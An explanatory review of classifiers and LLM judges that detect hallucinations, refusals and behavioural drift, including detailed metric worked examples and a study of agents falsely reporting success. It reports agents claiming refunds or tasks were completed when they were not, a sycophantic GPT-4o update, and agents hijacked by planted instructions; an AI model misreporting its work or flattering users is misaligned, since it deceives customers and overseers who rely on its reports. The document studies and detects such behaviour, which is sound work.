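# Detecting Hallucination, Refusal and Behavioural Drift in Language Model Outputs with Classifiers

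## What the detectors look for and how they are scored

A language model's false statements can read as smoothly as its true ones, and companies run these models at too large a scale for people to check every answer, so researchers build automatic detectors. A detector is a program that takes in what a model wrote, or a log of what it did, and returns a number that is higher when the output is more likely to contain what the detector was built to find. Many detectors look for factual errors (usually called hallucinations), refusals, or behavioural drift, which is an unintended change in how a model behaves. Some score ordinary chat answers. Others score agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking database or a mail client. The recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results is called a trace.

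### The three targets

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In its example, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and gave three different answers, all wrong.

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" in a second sense, for a statement that the model's source does not support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage dating Google's founding to 2001 but answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the passage. Researchers call agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the source faithfulness. Two hallucination detectors could therefore classify the Google answer differently and each be right according to its own labels. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026)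 further divides failures of faithfulness into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material the source lacks. The later benchmark HalluLens instead uses "extrinsic" for statements that the model's training data do not support, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts.

Agents also make a kind of false statement that is easier to check, which Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. The claim can be checked against the database regardless of how the message sounds.

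A refusal is a response that declines, wholly or partly, to do what the user asked. For example, a model asked for help with a tax form may reply "I can't help with that", or it may fill in half the form and decline the rest. A refusal may contain no false statements, and it is sometimes the right response. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives models clearly harmful requests, labels each reply as refusing or complying, and counts refusal as correct.

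Scoring refusals and errors together can hide how often a model makes false statements. OpenAI sorts responses to factual questions into accurate answers, errors, and abstentions, where the model gives no specific answer. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%. A monitor that counted both abstentions and errors as failures would report failure rates of 78% for the first model and 76% for the second, although the second made false statements almost three times as often.

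Drift differs from the other targets because no single output can show it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline tests of behaviour had generally looked good before the launch, and it began to restore an earlier version on April 28. One flattering reply would have proved little, since the old version could have written it too. The update changed how often such replies came, so detecting the drift requires a collection of outputs from before the update, another from after it, and a measure of the distance between them.

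*RADE* (2026) proposes one of the simplest such measures, which is the share of requests that get a different type of outcome (answer, abstain, pass to a human, authorise an action) when the same set is sent to both versions. If 14 of 200 requests change type, drift is 0.07. Comparing requests one by one catches changes that overall rates miss. If ten of the 200 requests move from answered to refused and another ten move from refused to answered, the refusal rate stays the same but drift is 0.10. *RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses answers that change from right to wrong, and that some of the changes it counts are improvements. A model that samples its words at random will also differ from itself on a second run, so a drift above zero needs to be compared with the result for an unchanged model.

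Drift measurements often rely on an ordinary detector. Kaplan has an AI model label every answer, then compares the labels for the old and new versions. A refusal detector that errs equally on both versions may do little harm to this comparison, but one that recognises the old version's phrasing better than the new one's will show a change in behaviour that never happened.

### A score, a threshold and some access

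Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, define a detector as a function that assigns each trace a score and a rule that flags the trace when the score reaches a threshold. They aim to detect agents that have followed an attacker's planted instructions, but the definition fits errors and refusals equally well. Each decision has four possible outcomes: the detector flags a real case (a true positive), misses a real case (a false negative), flags a harmless output (a false positive) or lets a harmless output pass (a true negative).

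Researchers choose the threshold, and in a fair test they do so before looking at the test data. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs at the twentieth percentile of the training scores for attacked traces, so that the rule flags 80% of those traces. The share may well be different on new data.

Detectors also differ in what they receive as input. Some take only the output. Advani converts each run into numbers with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those rare in the collection, and fits a simple classifier to the result. Other detectors also receive a source. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a traditional detector as a function of the question and answer, and adds to its own detector's input the passages that a search step retrieved for the model. An entailment model,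 which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, needs such a source to compare with the answer.

Some detectors use repeated samples. The operator asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) uses five samples per question. This method works best on questions like the title of Kalai's dissertation, since three different titles cannot all be right. The most intrusive detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 methods, including SAPLMA, which takes the last layer's activations at the final token (the last word or word-piece) and fits a logistic regression to labelled examples.

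Which methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Someone who reaches a model only through a company's interface cannot probe its activations, and an auditor who holds old logs of a withdrawn model cannot draw new samples from it. Text-based detectors also differ in how much of the text they use. Some of those that Abbasi and colleagues test use only tool names, the number of arguments and the length of each result, while another uses every word of the trace.

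An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label or score another model's output. It needs no training examples, and its prompt may contain the output alone or a source as well. A judge produces words, so the experimenter has to convert its verdict into a score. Advani asks each judge whether the agent completed its task and how confident the judge is. A verdict of "completed" with confidence 0.9 becomes a false-success score of 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence becomes 0.9. Cherif has the judge break an answer into separate claims and uses the share it finds unsupported. With an open model as judge, Abbasi and colleagues take the probability the model assigns to the word "true" in its verdict on each step and use the highest as the score. With a commercial model they count the flagged steps, which gives a much coarser score. The conversion is part of the detector, so changing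 it can alter the results even when the judge stays the same.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a detector has scored seven answers. Three contain errors and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Four are correct and score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold flags more answers.

| Threshold | Errors flagged (of 3) | Correct answers flagged (of 4) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
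|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Here the curve starts at the bottom left corner, rises to a true-positive rate of one third, moves right to a false-positive rate of one quarter, then rises to the top and runs along it to the right-hand corner. The area under the curve is a strip one quarter wide and one third high plus a block three quarters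 wide and 1 high, which gives 1/12 + 9/12 = 10/12, or 0.83.

This area is the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores above a randomly chosen correct answer, with a tie counting as half. The three errors and four correct answers make twelve pairs. The error at 0.9 scores above all four correct answers, and the errors at 0.6 and 0.4 each score above every correct answer except the one at 0.7. Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

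A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks backwards, and reversing its scores turns 0.4 into 0.6. Reversing them is legitimate when the direction is determined from separate data. Cherif found that three of six methods ranked backwards on the outputs of small models and reported them with their scores reversed, so those figures are better than anyone could have obtained without knowing the correct labels.

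AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* illustrates that curves of different shapes can enclose the same area. For example, a second detector might rank two errors first, then two correct answers, then the third error, then the other two correct answers. Like the first detector, it orders ten of the twelve pairs correctly, so its AUROC is also 0.83. With no false alarms allowed, it catches two errors where the first detector catches one. But to catch all three, it must flag two correct answers where the first flags one. Which detector is better depends on how much harm a missed error does, which AUROC does not measure.

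AUROC also does not depend on prevalence, the share of outputs that are real cases. If each of the four correct answers appeared ten times, giving forty correct answers and three errors, the AUROC would still be 0.83.

### Other measures

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real cases, and it depends on prevalence. In the enlarged set, the threshold of 0.4 still catches all three errors but also flags ten correct answers, so precision drops from 0.75 to 0.23. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the original seven answers, F1 is 0.86 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.50 at 0.9, so a published F1 is hard to interpret without the rule used to choose the threshold.

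Average precision, often written AUPRC, summarises precision across all levels of recall. In the small example, the precision values at the points where each error is found are 1.00, 0.67 and 0.75, which average to 0.81. Adding the copied correct answers lowers the average precision to 0.47, though the detector has not changed. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that random scores give an average precision equal to the prevalence. A value of 0.47 is therefore poor when half the outputs are errors and respectable when one in fourteen is.

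A detector is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the outputs scored near 0.8 are errors. Cherif measures this with expected calibration error, which sorts outputs into ten bins by score and averages the gap between the score and the observed frequency of errors, giving more weight to bins with more outputs. A detector can rank outputs well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score of a well-calibrated detector makes it poorly calibrated but doesn't change its AUROC.

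These figures are unstable when the sample is small. If the error at 0.4 had scored 0.05, the AUROC of the seven answers would be 0.58. Bootstrapping estimates this instability by drawing new samples of the same size from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the figure for each. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu draw 1,000 such samples, and Abbasi and colleagues draw 2,000. Outputs that concern the same question tend to be right or wrong together, and drawing them individually would make the interval too narrow, so Kaplan redraws whole questions with all their paraphrases.

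Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance. The formula in *Measuring agreement among several raters* subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by one minus chance agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Advani compared human and automatic labels on 200 failed runs, which the automatic method had divided evenly into false successes and honest failures, and found 91.5% agreement. Chance agreement with this even split is 50%, so the formula gives 0.83, slightly below the 0.86 that Advani reports. Kappa measures only consistency, so it doesn't detect mistakes that both labellers share, which are one source of the disputes over labels.

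### Training and test data

Experimenters train a detector on some labelled examples and test it on others, and how they divide the examples determines what the test measures. A random split assigns outputs to the two sets regardless of where they came from. Benchmarks often contain many attempts at the same task by different models, so a random split can put attempts at one task in both sets. The detector may then have seen a test task's names and prices in training and learned that attempts at that task usually fail.

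A task-disjoint split puts all attempts at a given task in either the training set or the test set, which removes that shortcut. A leave-one-model-out split trains the detector on the outputs of all models but one and tests it on the outputs of the remaining model, repeating this for each model. This tests whether the detector will still work when the company switches models, but the same tasks appear in both sets. A task-disjoint split doesn't test for a change of model, because the same models appear in both sets. Leaving out a whole domain, such as retail, is a harder test than either.

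Advani reports all of these for customer-service agents from eight model families. A detector built from TF-IDF features and boosted decision trees has an AUROC of 0.940 on a random split, 0.913 on average when one model is left out of training, and 0.825 on unseen tasks. Logistic regression on the same features scores lower on the random split (0.913) but slightly higher on unseen tasks (0.849). The difference on unseen tasks is about as large as the variation between repeated splits, so it is weak evidence that logistic regression is better. The random split alone would have favoured the trees, but the results on unseen tasks remove that reason to prefer them.

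### The main views

Researchers disagree about what information a detector needs. Advani argues that the text is enough, because false reports of success leave enough traces in wording and in the pattern of tool calls for a lightweight classifier to sort them for human review. But two agents can write the same sentence about a refund, one truly and one falsely, and a detector that reads only that sentence must score them alike, so the approach depends on true and false reports generally differing in wording. Jia and colleagues argue that a detector needs evidence, because what a model learned in training may be out of date or have gaps. Their approach is to compare each name, date and quantity with retrieved passages, which works only if the passages contain the answer. Others measure the model's uncertainty, using disagreement between repeated samples or the model's activations. This requires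 no source but may miss an error that the model repeats every time. Researchers also question how detectors are scored. Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress on hallucination comes from the way benchmarks present right and wrong answers, and Abbasi and colleagues argue that even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when real cases are rare.

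## The case for classifiers that read only the text

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, says that methods using only text outputs suit models that an operator can query but not inspect. A trained text classifier is also fast enough to score every run. Advani measured 1.19 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, against about four seconds for a call to an LLM judge. Detectors that use activations can be just as fast, but they need access to the model's internals. Those in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) score a run in about a millisecond or less.

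A classifier can also learn signs of unfinished work that a general-purpose judge may miss. The judge starts with assumptions about what a finished job looks like, and a confident closing message fits them. A classifier starts without those assumptions, so if confident closings in one company's logs tend to accompany unfinished work, it learns to score them as likely failures. Advani's study of false success offers the best evidence that this happens.

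### How a text becomes a score

TF-IDF turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word or phrase in the vocabulary. Advani's version counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, ignores those found in only one text and keeps at most 30,000. A word or phrase that occurs *t* times in a text starts with the value 1 + ln *t*, so a second mention adds less than the first. The program multiplies this value by a rarity factor, ln((1 + *N*)/(1 + *d*)) + 1, where *N* is the number of training texts and *d* is the number that contain the word or phrase. With 1,000 training texts, the factor is 1.0 for "the" if 999 of them contain it, and 3.3 for "successfully" if 99 do. Finally, the program rescales the list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which stops longer texts from getting larger values just because of their length.

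Logistic regression multiplies each phrase's value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Suppose the weights are 2 for "has been", 1.5 for "successfully" and −4 for "I cannot", the constant is −1, and every other phrase has a weight of zero. A message with values of 0.5 for "has been" and 0.6 for "successfully" has a sum of −1 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 0.9 and a score of 0.71. A message whose only weighted phrase is "I cannot", at 0.5, has a sum of −3 and a score of 0.05. Training searches for the weights that best fit the labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights. Advani also counts each false success about thirteen times as much as a success in training, because there are about thirteen successes for every false success. The scores therefore do not estimate how common false success is in the logs.

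Boosted trees start from the same numbers. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the value for "refund of" exceeds 0.1, and then adds a small positive or negative amount to the score. Training adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Advani uses 300 trees with up to six tests in a row. A tree can make the effect of "refund of" on the score depend on whether another phrase is present, whereas in logistic regression a phrase's weight is the same whatever else the text contains. Neither method uses word order beyond adjacent pairs.

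DeBERTa is an encoder, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. It represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the other tokens, so the list for "processed" can reflect a "not" several words earlier. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DeBERTa stores a token's content and position in separate lists. It calculates how strongly tokens influence each other by comparing content with content, content with position, and position with content. To make a detector, the experimenter adds a small output layer and continues training the whole network on labelled examples. The classifier in that paper also receives the question and a source, so it checks evidence as well as wording. Advani's classifier, which has 184 million parameters, receives only the trace,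 cut to its last 512 tokens.

### The study of false success

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Barres, Dong and colleagues introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). A language model plays the customer, and after the conversation a program checks whether the agent succeeded, usually from the final state of the database. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

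Advani then used two lists of text patterns to sort the failed runs by their final message. The first list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". Failed runs that matched only the first list counted as false successes (616 runs), and those that matched only the second counted as honest failures (753). Advani set aside the 361 runs that matched both lists or neither. The detectors learned to separate the 616 false successes from the 8,146 real successes.

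The second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where coding agents do errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. An agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, and AppWorld automatically checks what it did. Advani used failed runs from the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail". The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 of these runs and "fail" in 454. The detector's input is only the sequence of calls, such as GET_amazon_cart, and none of the agent's prose. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

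| Test | TF-IDF and logistic regression | TF-IDF and boosted trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, unseen tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| tau2-bench, unseen model (mean of 8) | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| tau2-bench, unseen domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| AppWorld, unseen tasks | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| AppWorld, unseen model (mean of 4) | not reported | 0.856 | not reported |

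DeBERTa did no better than word counts on tau2-bench, which suggests that most of the usable signal is in the vocabulary. Even cruder features have worked elsewhere. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) found that the numbers of tools, steps and agents were the most informative features for its detectors, and its boosted trees missed one of 86 anomalous runs on a research-writing task.

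The LLM judges did far worse. Advani tried five models with five prompts on tau2-bench, including one that told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.640, when the final message was removed. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's task description, including the list of expected actions. On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.537.

### Why the judges failed

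Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted confident language. The evidence comes from comparing two groups of failures on tau2-bench: false successes, where the agent hid its failure, and honest failures, where it admitted it. A judge that recognised both as failures and was equally sure each time would score them alike, for an AUROC of 0.5. All 25 combinations of judge and prompt had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30, because the judges consistently rated the honest failures as less complete than the false successes.

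The same reasoning undermines the AppWorld result. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. No agent in that test had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and, if equally confident each time, scored 0.5. The judges' score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that they were bad at recognising failure.

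The comparison on tau2-bench is fairer, but the detector had a large advantage because a random split let it train on about 6,100 labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had none. Naagarajan and Streif's results indicate how much this may matter. They used runs on *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, to build a text detector without any labelled failures. It measures how far the wording of a run is from the average wording of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.551, no better than those of several of Advani's judges. Their own judge, a Mistral model, scored 0.433, although it rarely mistook a failure for a success, since it labelled 99% of the runs failures.

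Judges can do much better with other evidence or instructions. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, showed judges screenshots from 931 runs of phone agents, and the best agreed with human labels on 90.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in Advani's study, reached 87.2%. Unlike a closing message, a screenshot shows what happened on the phone. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and told a 14-billion-parameter model to check every step against a written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults of four types and none of 100 clean runs. These tests are easier than tau2-bench in some respects, since the support desk always follows the same short script, but they show that LLM judges can sometimes recognise unfinished work. Advani's result applies to five models, none newer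 than 2025, reading customer service transcripts.

### What the labels let a classifier learn

On tau2-bench, the label depends partly on the final message, which is also the detector's input. Every false success contains a claim from one pattern list and no admission from the other, but Advani did not apply this filter to the successful runs. In some of those, the agent correctly declines a request or transfers the customer. A classifier can tell from the words "I cannot" that such a run is not a false success, without learning to judge whether claims are true. The thirty most important features of the boosted trees include "i cannot", "to a human", "unable to" and "shall i", which closely match the list of admissions.

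Advani checked for this circularity in three ways. The first was to remove those thirty features and retrain the detector. The AUROC on a random split barely changed, falling from 0.940 to 0.939. But the thirty account for only 22% of the total importance across the detector's 1,859 features, so the retrained detector may have relied on related phrases instead.

Another check removed the final message. A detector trained on the rest of the trace still reached 0.924, against 0.934 for one trained on the final message alone. This is better evidence, because the patterns were never applied to the rest of the trace. However, both scores are close to those from random splits and far above those for unseen tasks. Tau2-bench has only 279 tasks, so each appears about 35 times in the data, and recognising familiar tasks may account for much of the score. (A later section examines such shortcuts.)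 A test that separates these explanations would have to hide the final message and also use different tasks for training and testing.

The remaining check is AppWorld, where the label comes from a database field and the detector receives only calls, which removes the overlap in wording. But false successes and honest failures on AppWorld differ in what the agent wrote in the status field, and an operator can read that field directly. The operator needs to know which of the runs marked "success" really succeeded, and the 0.953 does not measure that, because the test contains no successful runs. The data for a better test appear to exist, since agents of the two designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, of which 1,425 failed and 589 succeeded.

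An agent can also fail a task without making a false claim. *τ-bench* counts a run as successful only if the agent makes exactly the expected database changes and its replies contain certain required strings. An agent that cancels one booking, truthfully reports this and forgets a second request fails, and the patterns would label the run a false success. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a tau2-bench task in which the airline does not allow changes to basic economy bookings. The model found a legitimate way to change the flights by upgrading the cabin first, but the benchmark scored this as a failure. A closing message that the flights "have been changed" would have been true. People who checked 100 of Advani's false-success labels confirmed 92, but their task was to classify the agent's closing behaviour, which is easier than verifying every claim in it.

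### How many false successes reviewers would find

Advani proposes the detector as a way to choose runs for human review. Of the 8,762 runs, 616 (7%) are false successes. Flagging the highest-scoring 10% would send about 876 runs to reviewers and, at the published recall of 72%, catch about 444 of the false successes. About half of the flagged runs would therefore be false successes, compared with one in fourteen if runs were picked at random.

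Advani reports 13% recall for the best judge at the same flag rate, but the judge and the detector were tested on different mixtures of runs. The judge's 58% precision implies that about 45% of its test runs were false successes. With that many, even a perfect detector that flags 10% of runs can find no more than 22% of them. If only 7% of runs were false successes, the judge would have roughly 16% recall and 11% precision. The detector would still find four to five times as many false successes as the judge.

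However, the paper's figures probably depend on the classifier having seen the same tasks in training. If the scores of false successes and real successes follow bell curves of the same width, the AUROC determines the recall at any flag rate. Under this assumption, the AUROC of 0.940 on a random split gives 72% recall and 50% precision at a flag rate of 10%, exactly as published, and the results at 5% and 20% are within a percentage point of the published figures. The AUROC of 0.825 for unseen tasks gives about 45% recall and 31% precision at the same 10% flag rate. The classifier would still be useful for choosing what to review, but more than two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

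### New models, new domains

A company that replaces its model can keep the detector with a modest loss in performance, at least while the tasks stay the same. When the boosted trees were tested on a model left out of training, their AUROC ranged from 0.847 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking to 0.957 for Claude Opus 4.5. Training on runs from 2024 models on the older benchmark and testing on tau2-bench gave an AUROC of about 0.73, so the wording of false success seems to change over time.

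AUROC falls further when the classifiers move between airline and retail, dropping below 0.70 for all three methods. Removing names and other specific entities from the text didn't help. Adding labelled examples from the new domain helped only the simplest method, logistic regression, which rose to 0.788 with 50 false successes and 50 successes, and to 0.827 with 100 of each. Boosted trees got worse with the same additions and ended near 0.54, probably because they overfitted to the few new examples. The telecom domain contains only 15 false successes, too few for a useful test.

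A text detector's performance can also depend on who the agent is talking to. Naagarajan and Streif changed the language model that played the customer and kept the agent's settings the same. The AUROC of their text detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of their activation-based detector went from 0.781 to 0.810. Their text detector is not a trained classifier, and a TF-IDF classifier trained on labels might be less affected. But Advani's traces also come from simulated customers, so the result is a reason to retest a TF-IDF classifier on real customers before relying on it.

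### The same sentence, true and false

A classifier that receives only the sentence "your refund has been processed" must give it the same score whether or not the agent issued the refund, and more data or a larger network cannot change that. If a share *a* of false successes and a share *b* of real ones end in this sentence, a random pair of one false and one real success has this same ending with probability *ab*, and AUROC counts each such tie as half. The detector's AUROC therefore cannot exceed 1 − *ab*/2, even if it separates all other messages perfectly. The limit is 0.82 if both shares are 60%, and 0.5 if every run ends in this sentence.

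A classifier can do no better with an ambiguous sentence than score it by how often it has been false in the past. That frequency depends on the agent. On tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so the same sentence may deserve quite different scores depending on which model wrote it.

Mohammadi's experiment shows the limit in practice, though it used a judge rather than a classifier. The four fault types mentioned above leave the final reply unchanged, as when an agent issues a correct refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. Shown only the request and the reply, the judge returned the same verdict, confidence and explanation for the faulty run and its clean original in all 151 pairs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals equally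 often, so recall alone would have made it look able to detect the faults.

A detector that reads the whole trace is less limited, since a missing refund call is visible there. But this helps only if the detector gives the call more weight than the conversation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a banking example in *Veritas*, a study of programs that check agents' work. They took a successful run and deleted the call that records the customer's identity check, together with its result. The agent still asked for the customer's details and the customer still gave them, but the database no longer had a record of the verification. One automatically written checker treated the conversation as proof and passed the run, which the benchmark's official checker rejected. Their remedy is to rely on the database whenever it bears on the question, which is a form of checking against evidence.

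Changes in wording can also make a detector miss false successes. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the final messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, without changing the tool calls. The boosted trees flagged 10 of the 50. A failed run that ends in a claim of success is a false success, so those 10 flags were correct and the detector missed the other 40. Advani instead counts the 10 flags as a sign that rewording can fool the detector. One likely reason for the misses is that the training data contained no honest failures, so the detector had no examples of what the rest of such a run looks like.

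## The case for checking an output against evidence

A true report of a refund and a false one can use the same words, so some researchers treat an error as a mismatch between a claim and the facts, and conclude that a detector must be given a source. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *RT4CHART* for companies that answer customers from their own documents. For example, whether a subscription includes priority email support varies between plans and changes over time, so a detector should check the answer against the policy document.

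Most of this research concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches passages and a language model answers from them. The same passages then serve as the source for checking the answer. Nearly all the studies call a statement a "hallucination" if the source does not support it, even if the statement is true.

### From claims to a score

A typical pipeline splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with a passage, uses an entailment model to estimate how likely the passage is to support the claim, combines the estimates into one score, and compares that score with a threshold.

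A language model usually splits the output into claims. Yu and colleagues require every claim to make sense on its own, without unresolved pronouns, and to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". They withhold the source at this step so that it can't influence how the model phrases the claims. Cherif pairs each claim with the passage closest to it in meaning.

In a simplified version of an example from Yu and colleagues, a help page gives the length of a free trial as 14 days and does not mention email support. A chatbot answers, "The free trial lasts 14 days and includes priority email support." This answer is split into two claims. Suppose the entailment model gives a probability of support of 0.97 for the trial length and 0.04 for the email support. Cherif's formula subtracts the average support from 1, which gives 1 − (0.97 + 0.04)/2 = 0.495. With a threshold of 0.5,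 the answer passes even though one of its two claims is invented. Yu and colleagues flag an answer if any claim lacks support. A numerical version of their rule subtracts the lowest support from 1, which gives 0.96.

Averaging works less well as answers get longer. With eight more supported claims at 0.97, the average-based score of the chatbot's answer falls to 0.12. A sound answer with ten loosely worded claims, each at 0.85, would score 0.15 and so rank as more suspicious than the chatbot's. But the stricter rule raises more false alarms on longer answers, because each extra claim is another chance for one. If the entailment model wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the rule flags 26% of sound answers with ten claims.

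Pairing each claim with a single passage fails when the evidence is scattered. In the full example, the help page has four sentences, and the chatbot also claims that new users who have verified their identity can extend the trial once, by seven days. That claim draws on three of the four sentences. Yu and colleagues first check each claim against overlapping windows of text, here two sentences long. No window holds all the evidence for the extension, so the verdict for each is "not in context". The judge then sees the whole page, with the earlier verdict as a hint, and finds the claim supported. Small windows are still useful because subtle contradictions are easy to miss in a long source, even for people. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators who compared single sentences with long sources were right only about 77% of the time.

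### Entailment models, off the shelf and fine-tuned

The method grew out of research on automatic summaries, where the source is always available. FactCC (2020) treated the consistency of a summary with its article as an entailment problem and trained a model on artificially generated errors. SummaC (2022) attributed the failures of earlier checkers to the use of entailment models trained on pairs of sentences to check whole documents. TRUE (2022) compared existing methods on a common set of datasets.

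Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, leave two existing entailment models unchanged and train only a small classifier on their outputs. They cut the source and the response into windows of 320 tokens, rather than splitting the response into claims. They run both models on pairs of windows and keep the highest and the average probabilities. They also add simple features such as length and word overlap. A linear classifier turns all these features into a score, which a further step calibrates. They choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70.

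Goswami and Kurra tested the system on HaluEval, a benchmark of question answering, dialogue and summarisation in which ChatGPT wrote the wrong responses on request. Scored per response, F1 was 0.98 for question answering, 0.78 for summaries and 0.74 for dialogue. On summaries, removing the probabilities of support lowered F1 by 4.5 points, while removing those of contradiction lowered it by 2.1. Missing support therefore seems to be a more useful signal than contradiction, though they note that HaluEval may contain more unsupported statements than contradictory ones.

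The system can also abstain. When it left the least certain tenth of the summaries unjudged, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.80. F1 hardly changed, which implies that recall dropped from 0.85 to about 0.77. In dialogue, recall dropped from 0.78 to about 0.67. The operator gets fewer false alarms but misses more errors, and someone still has to deal with the unjudged responses. The reported calibration errors, all about 0.01 or less, are probably too low, since Goswami and Kurra appear to have measured them on the same predictions they used to fit the calibration.

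Fine-tuning adapts the entailment model to the task. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning an off-the-shelf DeBERTa entailment model on 21,000 HaluEval responses raised its AUROC on 4,500 others from 0.650 to 0.977. Removing the source from the input lowered the model's F1 on summaries from 0.96 to 0.73, so it had been comparing the summaries with their sources. On question answering, F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. HaluEval's wrong answers evidently differ from its right ones in ways a model can detect without the source, so the high question-answering score is poor evidence that checking answers against a source works.

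The fine-tuned model also transferred badly to SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with research abstracts. Its AUROC was 0.515, and it labelled nearly every claim a hallucination. A model trained on biomedical papers and then fine-tuned on 484 SciFact examples reached 0.808, although the test set had only 106 examples.

Cherif's HalluScan is sometimes given more weight as evidence for entailment than it deserves. It reports a mean AUROC of 0.88 for entailment, well ahead of five other methods, but tested only eight questions from each of three datasets on four models. With four right and four wrong answers, there are only 16 pairs of right and wrong answers to rank, so reversing one pair changes the AUROC by 0.06. In a revised version with 150 questions and 600 responses, the AUROC for entailment fell to 0.584. Cherif had also switched to smaller models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters,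 so the larger sample may not explain the whole drop. About three quarters of the entailment scores were between 0.9 and 1.0, for right and wrong answers alike. On Natural Questions, the only one of the three datasets that supplies a passage with each question, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance.

### Marking the unsupported words

A score for a whole response doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. Span-level detectors mark the words that the source fails to support, and to train and test them researchers need people to have marked such words first. The usual dataset is the one that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, built from 2,965 inputs of three kinds:

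- 989 everyday questions from the MS MARCO dataset, each with three retrieved passages
- 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp, described by structured data and up to three reviews, for which the model had to write an overview
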